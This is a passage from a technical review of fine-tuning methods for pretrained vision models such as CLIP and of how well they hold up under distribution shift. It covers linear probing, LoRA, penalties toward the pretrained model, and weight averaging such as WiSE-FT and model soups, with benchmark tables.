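Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, proposed a mechanism for the loss. They analyzed a network with two linear layers, whose output for an input x is v · Bx. Pretraining supplies the feature layer B, while the final layer v is new and starts at random values or zero. Fine-tuning by gradient descent on the squared error then goes as follows:

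1. The new final layer gives wrong outputs, so the errors on the fine-tuning examples are large.
2. Training reduces them by changing both layers at once. The gradient for the features is −2 Σ (y − v · Bx) v xᵀ, so large errors cause large changes to B before the final layer has become useful.
3. Every term contains a training input x. The features therefore change only in directions that the fine-tuning inputs span, and stay exactly as pretraining left them in all other directions.
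4. The final layer adapts to the changed features. Shifted inputs also use the unchanged ones, which the final layer no longer fits.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues' theorem on starting weights uses the same fact about gradients. In their setting, the weights that training leaves unchanged act directly on the output, so good starting weights keep helping. In a two-layer network, however, unchanged features pass through a final layer that has adapted to different features.

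A small example shows the size of the effect. Inputs have two coordinates, the correct output is 2x₁ + 2x₂, and x₂ is 0 throughout the fine-tuning data. Pretraining has learned the feature x₁ + x₂, with weights (1, 1), so the final layer only needs to multiply it by v = 2. Full fine-tuning starts from v = 0 and trains on the input (1, 0), whose correct output is 2.

With very small steps, v² and b², where b is the first feature weight, grow by equal amounts, because the gradient for each weight is the error times the other weight. Since v starts at 0 and b at 1, v² = b² − 1 throughout. Training stops when v · b = 2, which gives b ≈ 1.60 and v ≈ 1.25.

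| Method | Feature weights | Final layer | Output for (1, 0) | Output for (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | | | 2 | 2 |
| Linear probe | (1, 1) | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Full fine-tuning | (1.60, 1) | 1.25 | 2 | 1.25 |
| Linear probe, then full fine-tuning | (1, 1) | 2 | 2 | 2 |

All three methods fit the fine-tuning data perfectly, but full fine-tuning is wrong on the new direction. Stopping early would make it worse, because v rises from 0 to only 1.25 and stays well below 2. Starting from a linear probe avoids the problem because the error is already 0, so fine-tuning changes nothing.

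Linear probing's advantage over full fine-tuning depends on good pretrained features. If pretraining had left the first weight at 0.5 instead of 1, the linear probe would learn v = 4 and output 4 for the input (0, 1). Full fine-tuning would end at v ≈ 1.37 and output 1.37, which is closer to the correct 2.

Kumar and colleagues proved a general version of this result. If the features are perfect and the shifted data extend beyond the directions of the fine-tuning data, a linear probe has zero error under shift, while full fine-tuning has nonzero error throughout training. Fine-tuning after a linear probe also keeps the error at zero if the features are perfect, but they proved no such guarantee for imperfect features. When the features are imperfect, full fine-tuning does better than a linear probe on reference data because it can repair them.

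### The comparison on ten shifts

To test this on real networks, Kumar and colleagues compared full fine-tuning, linear probing, and linear probing followed by full fine-tuning (LP-FT). They used a CLIP vision transformer for ImageNet and ResNet-50s with several kinds of pretraining for the other datasets. They chose hyperparameters by reference accuracy, without using the shifted data. The table gives percent accuracy under shift.

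| Fine-tuning data | Shifted test data | Full fine-tuning | Linear probe | LP-FT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.1 | 92.3 | 82.7 | 93.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | STL, another set of small object photographs | 82.4 | 85.1 | 90.7 |
| Living-17 | Other subtypes of the same animals | 77.8 | 82.2 | 82.6 |
| Entity-30 | Other subtypes of 30 broad categories | 60.7 | 63.2 | 62.3 |
| DomainNet sketches | Photographs, clip art and paintings | 55.5 | 79.7 | 80.7 |
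| FMoW, North America | Africa and Europe | 32.0 | 36.6 | 36.8 |
| ImageNet | Average of ImageNet-V2, -R, -Sketch and -A | 48.1 | 58.1 | 60.5 |
| Average of all ten shifts | | 59.3 | 66.2 | 68.9 |

On reference data, full fine-tuning averaged 85.1% accuracy, the linear probe 82.9% and LP-FT 85.7%. Full fine-tuning beat the probe by 2.2 points on reference data but trailed it by 6.9 under shift, while LP-FT had the highest average on both. The gap under shift was largest on DomainNet, where it partly reflects full fine-tuning's lower accuracy in general. Full fine-tuning also trailed the probe by 4.9 points on new sketches, DomainNet's reference data, possibly because it had only about 20,000 training images.

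The exceptions are consistent with the theory, which predicts that full fine-tuning does worse than the probe when the pretrained features are good and the shift is large. Full fine-tuning beat the probe under shift only on CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNet-V2, two test sets built to resemble the fine-tuning data. In a separate test on Living-17, Kumar and colleagues used a backbone with worse features, from an older contrastive method that was 10% less accurate on ImageNet. With that backbone, full fine-tuning also beat the probe under shift, 71% to 66%.

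They also measured the distortion directly. On Living-17, full fine-tuning moved the features of reference images by an average of 0.0188 and those of shifted images by 0.0167. The theory predicts that shifted images' features move less, but in its simplest case features don't change at all in directions the fine-tuning data doesn't cover, and here they moved nearly as far. LP-FT moved both sets of features about a twentieth as much, which better supports the idea that it works by preserving the features.

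### What distortion leaves unexplained

A linear probe can lose robustness even though it leaves the pretrained features unchanged. In Andreassen and colleagues' comparison, zero-shot CLIP had high effective robustness on ImageNet-V2, but CLIP with a linear probe had none. When they fine-tuned their own networks, training only the final layer instead of the whole network also made little difference to effective robustness. Some of the loss must therefore come from fitting the classifier to biased reference data, as in Cohen-Wang and colleagues' in-support shifts.

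LP-FT may also protect features only temporarily. Boursier and Flammarion (2026), in *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks*, studied a task that requires all the pretrained features and one new one. Without the new feature, a linear probe compensates by giving the old features the wrong weights. When full fine-tuning begins, these weights have to change, and the old features change with them.

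In their simulation, with 20 old features and 4,000 examples, LP-FT did well at first and then deteriorated, ending with about as much distortion as full fine-tuning. Training the feature layer much more slowly than the final layer caused almost no distortion and gave much better results on new data. A penalty on moving away from the pretrained weights, which the next section covers, did the same. They also proved that, with the slow-feature method, the number of examples needed to learn the new feature doesn't grow with the number of old features.

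Kumar and colleagues found the opposite ranking on Living-17, where LP-FT beat both a higher learning rate for the final layer and explicit penalties. Pretraining on ImageNet may already supply every feature needed to classify animals, leaving little to readjust after the probe. The simulation also tests new examples from the same distribution, so it shows damage to features but does not measure accuracy under shift.

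### Fine-tuning with few labels

In *Benchmarking Low-Shot Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, Singh, Sarangmath and colleagues (2023) tested whether these methods still work when labels are scarce. They fine-tuned on 1, 5 or about 13 images per class of ImageNet, on roughly 1,400 to 26,000 images of iWildCam, and on 3,000 to 30,000 images of Camelyon17. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over the three training-set sizes. The new classifiers were trained on frozen backbones, and the DINO model was pretrained on ImageNet.

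| Model | ImageNet, reference | ImageNet, shifted | iWildCam, reference | iWildCam, shifted | Camelyon17, reference | Camelyon17, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, zero-shot | 67.9 | 57.4 | 9.7 | 16.8 | 50.5 | 51.6 |
| CLIP, new classifier | 50.8 | 27.5 | 23.8 | 19.1 | 84.9 | 77.3 |
| DINO, new classifier | 56.7 | 22.0 | 27.4 | 19.8 | 86.9 | 84.3 |

On ImageNet, replacing CLIP's text-based zero-shot classifier with one learned from a few images halved its accuracy under shift, although its features did not change. With so few labels, keeping the zero-shot classifier is clearly better. On tissue slides, zero-shot CLIP has close to chance accuracy, so it needs some training. When both models were given new classifiers, DINO was 7 points more accurate than CLIP at the new hospital, despite its much smaller pretraining set.

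LP-FT was unreliable in these tests. Starting from MSN, an image-only backbone, it improved robustness with 1 or 5 images per ImageNet class but not with 13. With CLIP on the full iWildCam training set, its accuracy under shift was 6.1 points below the MSN baseline's. Averaging CLIP's weights from before and after fine-tuning, which a later section covers, was the only method that improved robustness on all three data sets at every training set size. Effective robustness is less meaningful on Camelyon17, where reference accuracy explained only half the variation in shifted accuracy among the baseline models.

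### Larger pretraining sets

In *Large Pretraining Datasets Don't Guarantee Robustness after Fine-Tuning in Image Classification*, Hwang, Cheung and colleagues (2024) found that models pretrained on more data were sometimes less robust after fine-tuning than models pretrained on less. They fine-tuned a model on one of eight variants of ImageNet, such as sketches, cartoons and corrupted images, tested it on the other seven, and repeated this for each variant. The table shows the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, for vision transformers of the same size that had already been trained on ImageNet's labels.

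| Main pretraining data | Full fine-tuning | Linear probe | LP-FT | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 1.3 million images | +1.3 | +0.7 | +2.3 | +0.9 |
| ImageNet-21k, 14 million images | −5.5 | −0.3 | −2.6 | −2.1 |
| OpenAI's CLIP data, 400 million pairs | −38.0 | −2.0 | −36.9 | −3.6 |
| LAION-2B, 2 billion pairs | −38.1 | −2.0 | −37.1 | −3.6 |

The CLIP models were more accurate under shift than the ImageNet model before fine-tuning and far less accurate after it. The rows differ in pretraining method as well as data, but the pattern also held among CLIP models of the same design. With full fine-tuning, the model pretrained on 100 million LAION pairs lost 7.3 points, the one pretrained on 400 million lost 23.8, and the one pretrained on 2 billion lost 33.0.

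Most of the collapse seems to come from the training settings. Hwang and colleagues used ordinary gradient descent with momentum and a learning rate of 0.001. Switching to the AdamW optimizer with a learning rate of 0.00001 reduced the LAION-2B model's drop from 38.1 points to 4.8. The two CLIP models were still the least robust after fine-tuning, so the ranking depends less on the training settings than the size of the gap does. Drops were also much larger when a CLIP model was fine-tuned on only a few ImageNet images per class.

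Newer models have the same weakness. Under the original settings, Google's SigLIP lost 21.3 points and its successor, SigLIP 2, lost 25.7. Architecture also made a difference. A convolutional CLIP model trained on LAION-2B lost 16.9 points, while a vision transformer lost 37.4.

### Low-rank adapters

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), shown in the last column of the table, freezes the pretrained weights and learns a small correction to them. For a 768 × 768 weight matrix, it learns two thin matrices, such as 768 × 8 and 8 × 768, and adds their product to the original. This leaves 12,288 numbers to train instead of 589,824, which limits how the features can change.

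In *Matched-Learning-Rate Analysis of Attention Drift and Transfer Retention in Fine-Tuned CLIP*, Xia (2026) compared LoRA with full fine-tuning in 80 runs, using the same four learning rates for both. Xia fine-tuned a CLIP model on satellite images or photographs of cat and dog breeds, then tested its zero-shot accuracy on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes. Accuracy was 60.2% before fine-tuning. After training on the pet photographs, it averaged 8.5% with full fine-tuning and 58.0% with LoRA.

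That average makes LoRA look too good, because it includes the lowest learning rate, at which LoRA had barely learned the task and reached only 19.1% on pets. Comparing each method at its best setting is fairer. LoRA then scored 91.9% on pets and 51.9% on CIFAR-100, against 91.2% and 5.0% for full fine-tuning. This is strong evidence that LoRA forgets less, but weaker evidence about robustness, since CIFAR-100 is a different task and Andreassen and colleagues' networks lost effective robustness even when they had not forgotten their old task.

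LoRA can also fail outright. When Hwang and colleagues applied it to a CLIP model that still had its zero-shot classifier, average accuracy on the other ImageNet variants fell from 53.5% to 1%. Training had broken down, which a different learning rate might have prevented.

In *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning*, Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues (2025) started with a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21k's class labels. They fine-tuned it on one DomainNet style at a time and tested it on the others. Accuracy under shift closely followed reference accuracy. Full fine-tuning did best and linear probing worst, with LoRA and similar methods about equal to one another. Kumar and colleagues saw the reverse on DomainNet, where linear probing was 24 points ahead of full fine-tuning. Their own conditions suggest that the results differ because features learned mostly from labeled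 photographs may be too poor on sketches and clip art to be worth preserving.

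## Fine-tuning that is held close to the pretrained model

Robust fine-tuning tries to gain reference accuracy without losing the pretrained model's accuracy under shift. Most of its methods add a penalty R to the ordinary classification loss:

L = L_task + λ · R

R grows as the model moves away from its pretrained state, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Setting λ = 0 gives plain fine-tuning. At a very large λ, the model barely changes and keeps its zero-shot accuracy on every test. The penalty is useful only if some λ in between does better than a compromise between those two models. The methods differ mainly in which part of the pretrained model they preserve.

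### Weights

L2-SP penalizes the squared distance between the weights θ and their pretrained values θ₀:

R = ‖θ − θ₀‖²

Ordinary weight decay pulls the weights toward zero, whereas L2-SP pulls them back to their pretrained values. Projection methods replace the pull with a limit γ on the distance. After a training step, they set

θ ← θ₀ + min(1, γ / ‖θ − θ₀‖) · (θ − θ₀)

If the weights may move at most a distance of 1 from their pretrained values and a step takes them to 1.25, the projection keeps 80% of the total change. TPGM, a projection method, learns a separate limit for each layer.

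Holding the weights close to their pretrained values can greatly reduce reference accuracy. In *Feed Two Birds with One Scone*, Yuan, Meng and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned several CLIP models on ImageNet with a range of penalties. On the ViT-B/16, L2-SP scored 75.5% on ImageNet, against 81.3% for plain fine-tuning, but averaged 62.4% over four shifted sets, against 54.6%. On a ResNet-50, it lost 11.8 points on ImageNet and scored 42.4% under shift, still below the zero-shot model's 43.6%. Projection reduced ImageNet accuracy less in *The Geometry of Robustness* (Chopra, Halbe and colleagues, 2026). On a ViT-B/32, the projection method TPGM scored 0.7 points lower than plain fine-tuning on ImageNet and 0.9 points higher on average over three shifted sets.

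Distance between weights is also an indirect measure of how much a model's behavior has changed. Ypsilantis, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Infusing fine-grained visual knowledge to Vision-Language Models*, fine-tuned Google's SigLIP to match photographs of products and then tested how well it still matched photographs of food. A penalty on changes in the weights preserved its performance on food only when the penalty was so strong that the model learned nothing about products. A penalty on changes in the embeddings did preserve it, though performance on products fell as that penalty grew.

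### Features

The simplest feature penalty compares the features φ that the two models compute for the same image:

R = average of ‖φ_θ(x) − φ₀(x)‖²

Penalizing the squared difference between the fine-tuned and pretrained features directly guards against the distortion that Kumar and colleagues described. LDIFS applies this penalty on the fine-tuning images. MIRO, which Cha and colleagues introduced in 2022, is more flexible. It learns a variance for each feature and divides the squared difference by it, with an added term that stops the variances from growing without limit. The penalty is then smaller for features that the new task needs to change, while the others stay close to their pretrained values.

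In *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models*, Morelli, Uselis and colleagues (2026) measured how much of the pretrained model the simple penalty preserves. They used a sparse autoencoder, a small network that splits a feature vector into many components, only a few of which are active at once. Ideally, each component has a meaning, such as "ladder". Plain fine-tuning on ImageNet kept only 19% of the pretrained model's components. Fine-tuning with the penalty kept 67% and left the overall geometry of the features almost unchanged. Their own method lets existing components become stronger or weaker but penalizes new ones. To recognize a fire truck, for instance, the model may give more weight to "ladder" and less to "red paint". They report that this method matches or beats the best earlier methods, but that the simple penalty recovers most of the robustness.

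Xiao, Tang and colleagues (2023) reported similar results earlier in *Masked Images Are Counterfactual Samples for Robust Fine-tuning*. They fine-tuned a CLIP ViT-B/32 on ImageNet and averaged its accuracy over five shifted sets. Plain fine-tuning scored 44.2%, and adding the feature penalty raised this to 51.3%. They then applied the penalty to images whose main object was covered with patches from another picture, which breaks the link between the object and its usual background. This raised the average to 53.1%. Reference accuracy also rose, from 75.9% with plain fine-tuning to 76.9% with the penalty and 77.5% with the altered images.

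### Outputs

CAR-FT holds fixed what the model concludes about an image's context, for example whether it is a photograph or a sketch. CLIP can estimate this from its text prompts, and the penalty is

R = KL( p₀(context | x) ‖ p_θ(context | x) )

where KL measures how far one probability distribution is from another. CLIPood, a 2023 method by Shu and colleagues, adds no distance penalty. It keeps CLIP's text embeddings as the classifier, demands a wider margin between classes whose names are less alike, and averages the weights over the course of training. The classes thus keep the relations that CLIP's language model gave them.

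Yuan and colleagues argue that a penalty should apply to the model's whole input-output function, and above all to unfamiliar inputs. Since shifted images are unavailable in training, they distort the ImageNet images at random and use two terms. With x̃ for the distorted copy of x,

R₁ = average of |f_θ(x̃) − f₀(x̃)|²

R₂ = average of KL( f_θ(x) ‖ f_θ(x̃) )

The first holds the predictions near those of the pretrained model. The second encourages the fine-tuned model to give similar answers for an image and its distorted copy, and doesn't involve the pretrained model. On the ViT-B/16, the two together reached 83.3% accuracy on ImageNet and 63.0% under shift, against 82.7% and 59.3% for CAR-FT. On the ResNet-50, the combination was the only method that beat the zero-shot model under shift (46.3% against 43.6%).

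It is unclear whether the gain under shift came mainly from the term that keeps the model close to the pretrained one or the term that encourages consistency under distortion. In the ablation table for the ViT-B/16, the consistency term alone gave 62.7% under shift and the closeness term alone gave 58.8%, but the discussion of the same experiment on the ViT-B/32 describes the results the other way round. If the table is right, most of the gain came from consistency, and closeness to the pretrained model added little.

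### The pretraining task and the geometry of the embeddings

Plain fine-tuning usually discards CLIP's text network and trains the image network with a classification layer. FLYP ("finetune like you pretrain") keeps both networks and CLIP's contrastive loss. It turns each label into a caption such as "a photo of a dog" and trains the networks to match images with captions. FLYP aims to preserve robustness by keeping the pretraining objective, and it needs no λ.

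The contrastive loss suits labeled data imperfectly because it treats every other caption in the batch as wrong, even one for the same class. With 512 images drawn evenly from 1,000 classes, about 40% of the images share their class with at least one other, so the loss pushes them away from a correct caption. Oh, Kang and Ryu (2026), in *Re-calibrated Contrastive Loss for Transformation-Aware Prompt Conditioning in Vision-Language Models*, count all captions of the right class as correct. The usual way of doing this divides the learning signal among those captions, so they add a term that compares the total evidence for the right class with the total for the other classes. This term doesn't weaken as the number of correct captions grows. Their prompts also name the distortion applied to the image.

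Suzuki, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2025), in *Difference Vector Equalization for Robust Fine-tuning of Vision-Language Models*, found that FLYP still disturbs the relative positions of the embeddings. Their method, DiVE, adds a penalty on 3 million captioned web images that have nothing to do with the fine-tuning task:

1. For each web image x, compute how far fine-tuning has moved its embedding, u = f_θ(x) − f₀(x). Do the same for its caption, which gives v.
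2. Keep a running average m of all these movements.
3. Penalize ‖u − m‖² + ‖v − m‖², so that everything moves by the same amount in the same direction.
4. Penalize ‖u − v‖², so that each image moves together with its own caption.

If every embedding moves by m, the difference between any two stays the same, since (a + m) − (b + m) = a − b. This is relevant to the problem in Kumar and colleagues' analysis, where some features moved and others did not.

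Suzuki and colleagues compared DiVE with SnD, a method that uses the same web images but penalizes any movement of their embeddings. Averaged over five shifted sets, DiVE scored 63.2% and SnD 60.7%, a gap they attribute to DiVE letting the embeddings move. That explanation is doubtful, because the embeddings have length 1 and DiVE moved them by only about 0.0001 to 0.001 on average. DiVE's penalty also had a weight of 1,000, compared with 1 for SnD's. But they report that a stronger SnD penalty badly hurt reference accuracy, so the difference in penalty strength doesn't fully explain the gap either.

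Some of DiVE's advantage over methods that train on ImageNet alone comes from its extra, more varied data. FLYP, which uses no web images, averaged 59.5%, while DiVE averaged 60.6% with 8,000 captioned images, 62.3% with 118,000 and 63.2% with 3 million. DiVE also needs 2.7 times as much memory as FLYP and 1.6 times as much time.

### Flat minima

Another idea is that fine-tuned models fail because their loss is too sharply curved, meaning that a small change to the weights raises it steeply. GRACE, the method of Chopra and colleagues, trains low-rank adapters on a frozen CLIP model and adds the loss under the worst nearby change of weights,

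R = max over ‖Δ‖ ≤ ρ of L_task(θ + Δ)

with larger changes allowed in the layers where curvature is greatest. The images in this term are adversarially perturbed, and a further term keeps the features of clean and perturbed images together.

GRACE made the model's loss landscape flatter and the model far more resistant to adversarial perturbations. It classified 25.4% of attacked ImageNet images correctly, compared with 0% for plain fine-tuning. It didn't help with natural shifts. On the ViT-B/32, its average accuracy over ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch was 54.4%, below both the zero-shot model (55.6%) and plain fine-tuning (56.0%). On ImageNet-A it scored 20.0%, compared with 32.7% for the zero-shot model. The abstract reports a higher figure, 57.0%, because it averages that 54.4% with the accuracy on eight unrelated data sets.

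*The Geometry of Robustness* thus gives little evidence that flatness makes models robust to natural shifts. Its flattest model did the worst of these three under such shifts, though the adversarial training may be the cause. *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations* (2026) instead penalizes the complexity of the learned function, and reports gains over plain fine-tuning on ImageNet and all five shifted sets.

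### The methods on one backbone

The table gives accuracy in percent for CLIP's ViT-B/16 after fine-tuning on ImageNet. The first five rows come from Suzuki and colleagues, the next four from Yuan and colleagues, and the last from Xiao and colleagues. The final column gives the mean accuracy on the four shifted sets that all three groups used. LP-FT is linear probing followed by full fine-tuning.

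| Method | ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-Sketch | Shifted mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 68.3 | 61.9 | 77.7 | 50.0 | 48.3 | 59.5 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 81.3 | 71.2 | 66.1 | 37.8 | 46.1 | 55.3 |
| LP-FT (2022) | 81.7 | 72.1 | 73.5 | 47.6 | 50.3 | 60.9 |
| FLYP (2023) | 82.2 | 73.0 | 71.5 | 48.4 | 49.7 | 60.7 |
| DiVE (2025) | 82.5 | 73.8 | 77.3 | 54.9 | 52.9 | 64.7 |
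| L2-SP | 75.5 | 68.4 | 78.7 | 52.1 | 50.3 | 62.4 |
| LDIFS | 81.4 | 67.0 | 73.6 | 50.1 | 51.0 | 60.4 |
| CAR-FT | 82.7 | 72.9 | 71.1 | 43.9 | 49.2 | 59.3 |
| Function-space penalty (2025) | 83.3 | 73.7 | 75.5 | 50.2 | 52.7 | 63.0 |
| Masked images (2023) | 82.4 | 73.4 | 78.1 | 53.5 | 53.4 | 64.6 |

Suzuki and colleagues say their backbone was trained on LAION-400M, but its zero-shot scores on these sets are within 0.1 points of the other two groups' scores, so all three almost certainly used the same model. The table includes no 2026 methods. GRACE's detailed results are for the ViT-B/32, and Oh and colleagues left out ImageNet-V2.

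Small differences between rows from different research groups mean little, because the training recipe matters as much as the method. FLYP averaged 60.7% under shift in Suzuki and colleagues' runs and 56.3% in those of Yuan and colleagues, who used a higher learning rate and smaller batches. This 4.4-point gap is larger than the gap between DiVE and the function-space penalty. On the wildlife photographs of iWildCam, Yuan and colleagues' method raised macro F1 on new cameras by 17 points, from 22.3 to 39.3. But plain fine-tuning of the same kind of network already reached 35.0 in Suzuki and colleagues' runs, and DiVE raised that by 2.2 points.

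### More robustness, or a better compromise?

The best methods (DiVE, the function-space penalty and the masked-image method) all beat the zero-shot model on the shifted mean while gaining 14 or 15 points on ImageNet. Progress since 2023 has been slight, as DiVE and the masked-image method are within 0.1 points of each other on both measures. Even simple interpolation between the zero-shot weights and those of a plainly fine-tuned model gave 81.7% on ImageNet and 64.4% on the shifted mean in Xiao and colleagues' tests.

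More than half of DiVE's gain over the zero-shot model comes from ImageNet-V2 (11.9 points), the set most like the fine-tuning data. On ImageNet-R it lost 0.4 points. These are the gains one would expect from a better ImageNet classifier, and effective robustness shows it. By the trend line that Andreassen and colleagues fitted for ImageNet-V2, the models in the table have the following effective robustness, in points:

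| Method | Predicted ImageNet-V2 accuracy | Actual | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 55.4 | 61.9 | 6.5 |
| L2-SP | 63.3 | 68.4 | 5.0 |
| DiVE | 71.8 | 73.8 | 2.0 |
| Masked images | 71.7 | 73.4 | 1.7 |
| Function-space penalty | 72.9 | 73.7 | 0.9 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 70.3 | 71.2 | 0.9 |

Effective robustness also falls on sketches, but the loss is milder. By Mayilvahanan and colleagues' estimate of the trend, the zero-shot model has an effective robustness of roughly 34 points on sketches. The ResNet-101 that scored 27.6% on sketches has lower reference accuracy than DiVE, so if it is typical, DiVE's 52.9% amounts to an effective robustness of at most 25 points. Fine-tuning close to the pretrained model preserves much of the robustness to renditions but little of the robustness to ImageNet-V2. None of these methods increases effective robustness on either set.

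### How the settings were chosen

The penalty strength λ determines how close a model stays to the pretrained one, so choosing it by shifted accuracy would mean tuning on the test data. Suzuki and colleagues tried five values of λ and picked one using ImageNet's validation images, without the shifted sets. They report reference accuracy on the same images, so that figure is slightly inflated. Xiao and colleagues held out 10,240 training images for model selection, but they report two versions of their method. The table shows the one with the better shifted scores. The other has higher reference accuracy, 82.5% on ImageNet, but its shifted mean is 63.6%, a point lower. Yuan and colleagues don't say how they chose their weights.

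Ypsilantis and colleagues point out that tuning on reference data alone doesn't measure how much general ability a model is losing. They hold out a second validation set from a broad collection unrelated to the task and use both sets to choose the penalties. None of the ImageNet comparisons above does this. Researchers have also developed these methods against the same few shifted sets for years, so the methods are likely somewhat fitted to those sets even where nobody used them to set λ.

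## Averaging weights and ensembling predictions

A penalty toward the pretrained model fixes the balance between reference and shifted accuracy during training, so changing the balance means training again. Weight averaging lets researchers choose the balance after training. They fine-tune a model in the ordinary way, then average its parameters with those of another model of the same architecture. The result is a single network that takes no more compute to run than either original.

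### Mixing zero-shot and fine-tuned weights

Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, call their version WiSE-FT. It has two steps:

1. Fine-tune CLIP on the task's data, starting from its zero-shot classifier.
2. Replace every parameter with a weighted average of its values before and after fine-tuning:

θ = (1 − α) · θ_zero-shot + α · θ_fine-tuned

The averaged model is the zero-shot model at α = 0 and the fine-tuned model at α = 1. A parameter that fine-tuning moved from 0.40 to 0.60 becomes 0.45 at α = 0.25. The table gives percent accuracy for a large CLIP model (ViT-L/14) fine-tuned on ImageNet. The last column, in percentage points, applies Andreassen and colleagues' trend line for ImageNet-V2.

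| α | ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-A | Average of five shifted sets | Effective robustness on ImageNet-V2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76.6 | 70.5 | 89.0 | 77.6 | 73.3 | 5.9 |
| 0.25 | 84.2 | 77.5 | 90.3 | 81.0 | 77.1 | 3.4 |
| 0.5 | 86.8 | 79.5 | 89.4 | 79.9 | 76.9 | 1.9 |
| 0.75 | 87.0 | 78.8 | 86.1 | 75.2 | 74.1 | 0.9 |
| 1 | 86.2 | 76.8 | 79.8 | 65.4 | 68.6 | 0.0 |

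At α = 0.5, the mixture was more accurate than either of the two models it combined, both on ImageNet and on average across the shifted datasets, where it led the fine-tuned model by 8.3 points and the zero-shot model by 3.6. Its effective robustness on ImageNet-V2 was still well below the zero-shot model's, as with the penalty methods.

WiSE-FT also helped on six other shifts. Macro F1 on iWildCam's new cameras rose from 39.9 after fine-tuning to 46.1, and worst-region accuracy on FMoW rose from 46.0% to 49.5%. The largest gains came on two tests of small changes between video frames, where scores rose from 86.5% to 95.5% and from 66.5% to 89.7%. The zero-shot model had scored 95.9% and 95.8% on these tests, so WiSE-FT recovered most, but not all, of what fine-tuning had lost.

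Wortsman and colleagues recommend α = 0.5 when nothing is known about the shift. For two CLIP models, choosing the best α on the test sets improved the average of reference and shifted accuracy by at most 0.4 points over that default. The default suits some other models less well. A vision transformer pretrained on Google's JFT images lost 2.5 points on ImageNet at α = 0.5, while α = 0.8 kept ImageNet accuracy within 0.2 points and raised accuracy under shift by 2.2 points. With only one labeled image per class, mixtures close to the zero-shot model did best, and the best α rose with the number of labels. Trying another α requires only an evaluation, but the evaluation data must resemble the shift.

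Mixing also makes the choice of training settings less risky. When Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned a smaller CLIP model for 10 passes, learning rates of 0.00003 and 0.000003 gave accuracies that differed by only 0.3 points on ImageNet but by up to 8 points under shift. Someone with only reference data could not have seen the larger difference. After mixing, the model from the higher learning rate did at least as well as models from any other setting they tried.

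### When only the final layer changes

If fine-tuning trains only the final layer, averaging weights is exactly the same as output ensembling. Both models then compute the same features g(x), and each multiplies them by its own matrix of final weights, W₀ or W₁, to get class scores:

g(x) · [(1 − α)W₀ + αW₁] = (1 − α) · g(x)·W₀ + α · g(x)·W₁

The left side averages the weights, and the right side averages the scores.

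Averaging scores favors whichever model is more confident. Suppose the zero-shot classifier gives a sketch of a dog a score of 6 for "dog" and 2 for "cat", while the fine-tuned classifier gives it 3 and 4. The averages are 4.5 and 3, so the mixture correctly predicts "dog". Wortsman and colleagues found that the zero-shot classifier had the wider margin between its top two scores under shift, while the fine-tuned one had the wider margin on ImageNet. When the two disagreed, the mixture agreed with the zero-shot classifier more often on every shifted set except ImageNet-V2.

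### Why the average of two networks can work

A network's output is not a linear function of all its weights, so the average of two good networks can be useless. For example, suppose a network has two weights, v and b, and outputs v · b · x. The weights (1, 2) and (−1, −2) both give 2x, but their average is (0, 0), which always outputs 0. Averaging works much better when the two sets of weights are close together. The weights (1, 2) and (1.2, 1.7) give 2x and 2.04x, and their average gives 2.035x.

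Real networks behave similarly. A 2020 study by Frankle and colleagues trained pairs of networks on ImageNet from the same random start, but with the images in different orders. Averaging the weights of each pair produced a network that did no better than guessing. When the two networks shared the first part of their training, the average lost no accuracy. Another 2020 study, by Neyshabur and colleagues, found that two models fine-tuned from one pretrained network can also be averaged without a drop in accuracy. This property is called linear mode connectivity, because accuracy stays high along the straight line between the two sets of weights. Pretraining evidently settles enough of the network's internal arrangement that later training seldom undoes it.

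WiSE-FT relies on a slightly different line, from the pretrained model's weights to those of its fine-tuned version. Wortsman and colleagues found that, on ImageNet and all five shifted sets, accuracy along this line was never below the corresponding weighted average of the two endpoints' accuracies. It is still an open question why this holds for shifted images as well as familiar ones.

The connection breaks when fine-tuning moves the weights too far. High learning rates are the best-documented cause, and long fine-tuning presumably can have the same effect, since it also lets the weights move further. Starting the final layer from different random values in each run can also break the connection.

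### Model soups

Teams usually fine-tune many models with different settings and keep the one with the best validation accuracy. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (*Model soups*, 2022) instead average the models' weights. A uniform soup averages all of them. A greedy soup adds models one at a time, from highest validation accuracy to lowest, and keeps each only if the average's validation accuracy doesn't fall. Its validation accuracy therefore can't be lower than the best single model's.

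They fine-tuned 72 copies of CLIP's ViT-B/32 on ImageNet, varying the learning rate, training length, data augmentation and other settings. The greedy soup includes five of them. Accuracy is in percent, and the shifted column shows the average across five test sets.

| Method | ImageNet | Shifted | Networks to run per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single model on ImageNet | 80.38 | 47.83 | 1 |
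| Second-best single model | 79.89 | 43.87 | 1 |
| Uniform soup | 79.97 | 51.45 | 1 |
| Greedy soup | 81.03 | 50.75 | 1 |
| Output ensemble | 81.19 | 50.77 | 72 |
| Greedy output ensemble | 81.90 | 49.44 | One per chosen model |

The two best single models are half a point apart on ImageNet but 4 points apart under shift, so choosing a model by ImageNet accuracy is close to choosing at random as far as robustness is concerned. Both soups avoided this problem and beat the best single model under shift by about 3 points.

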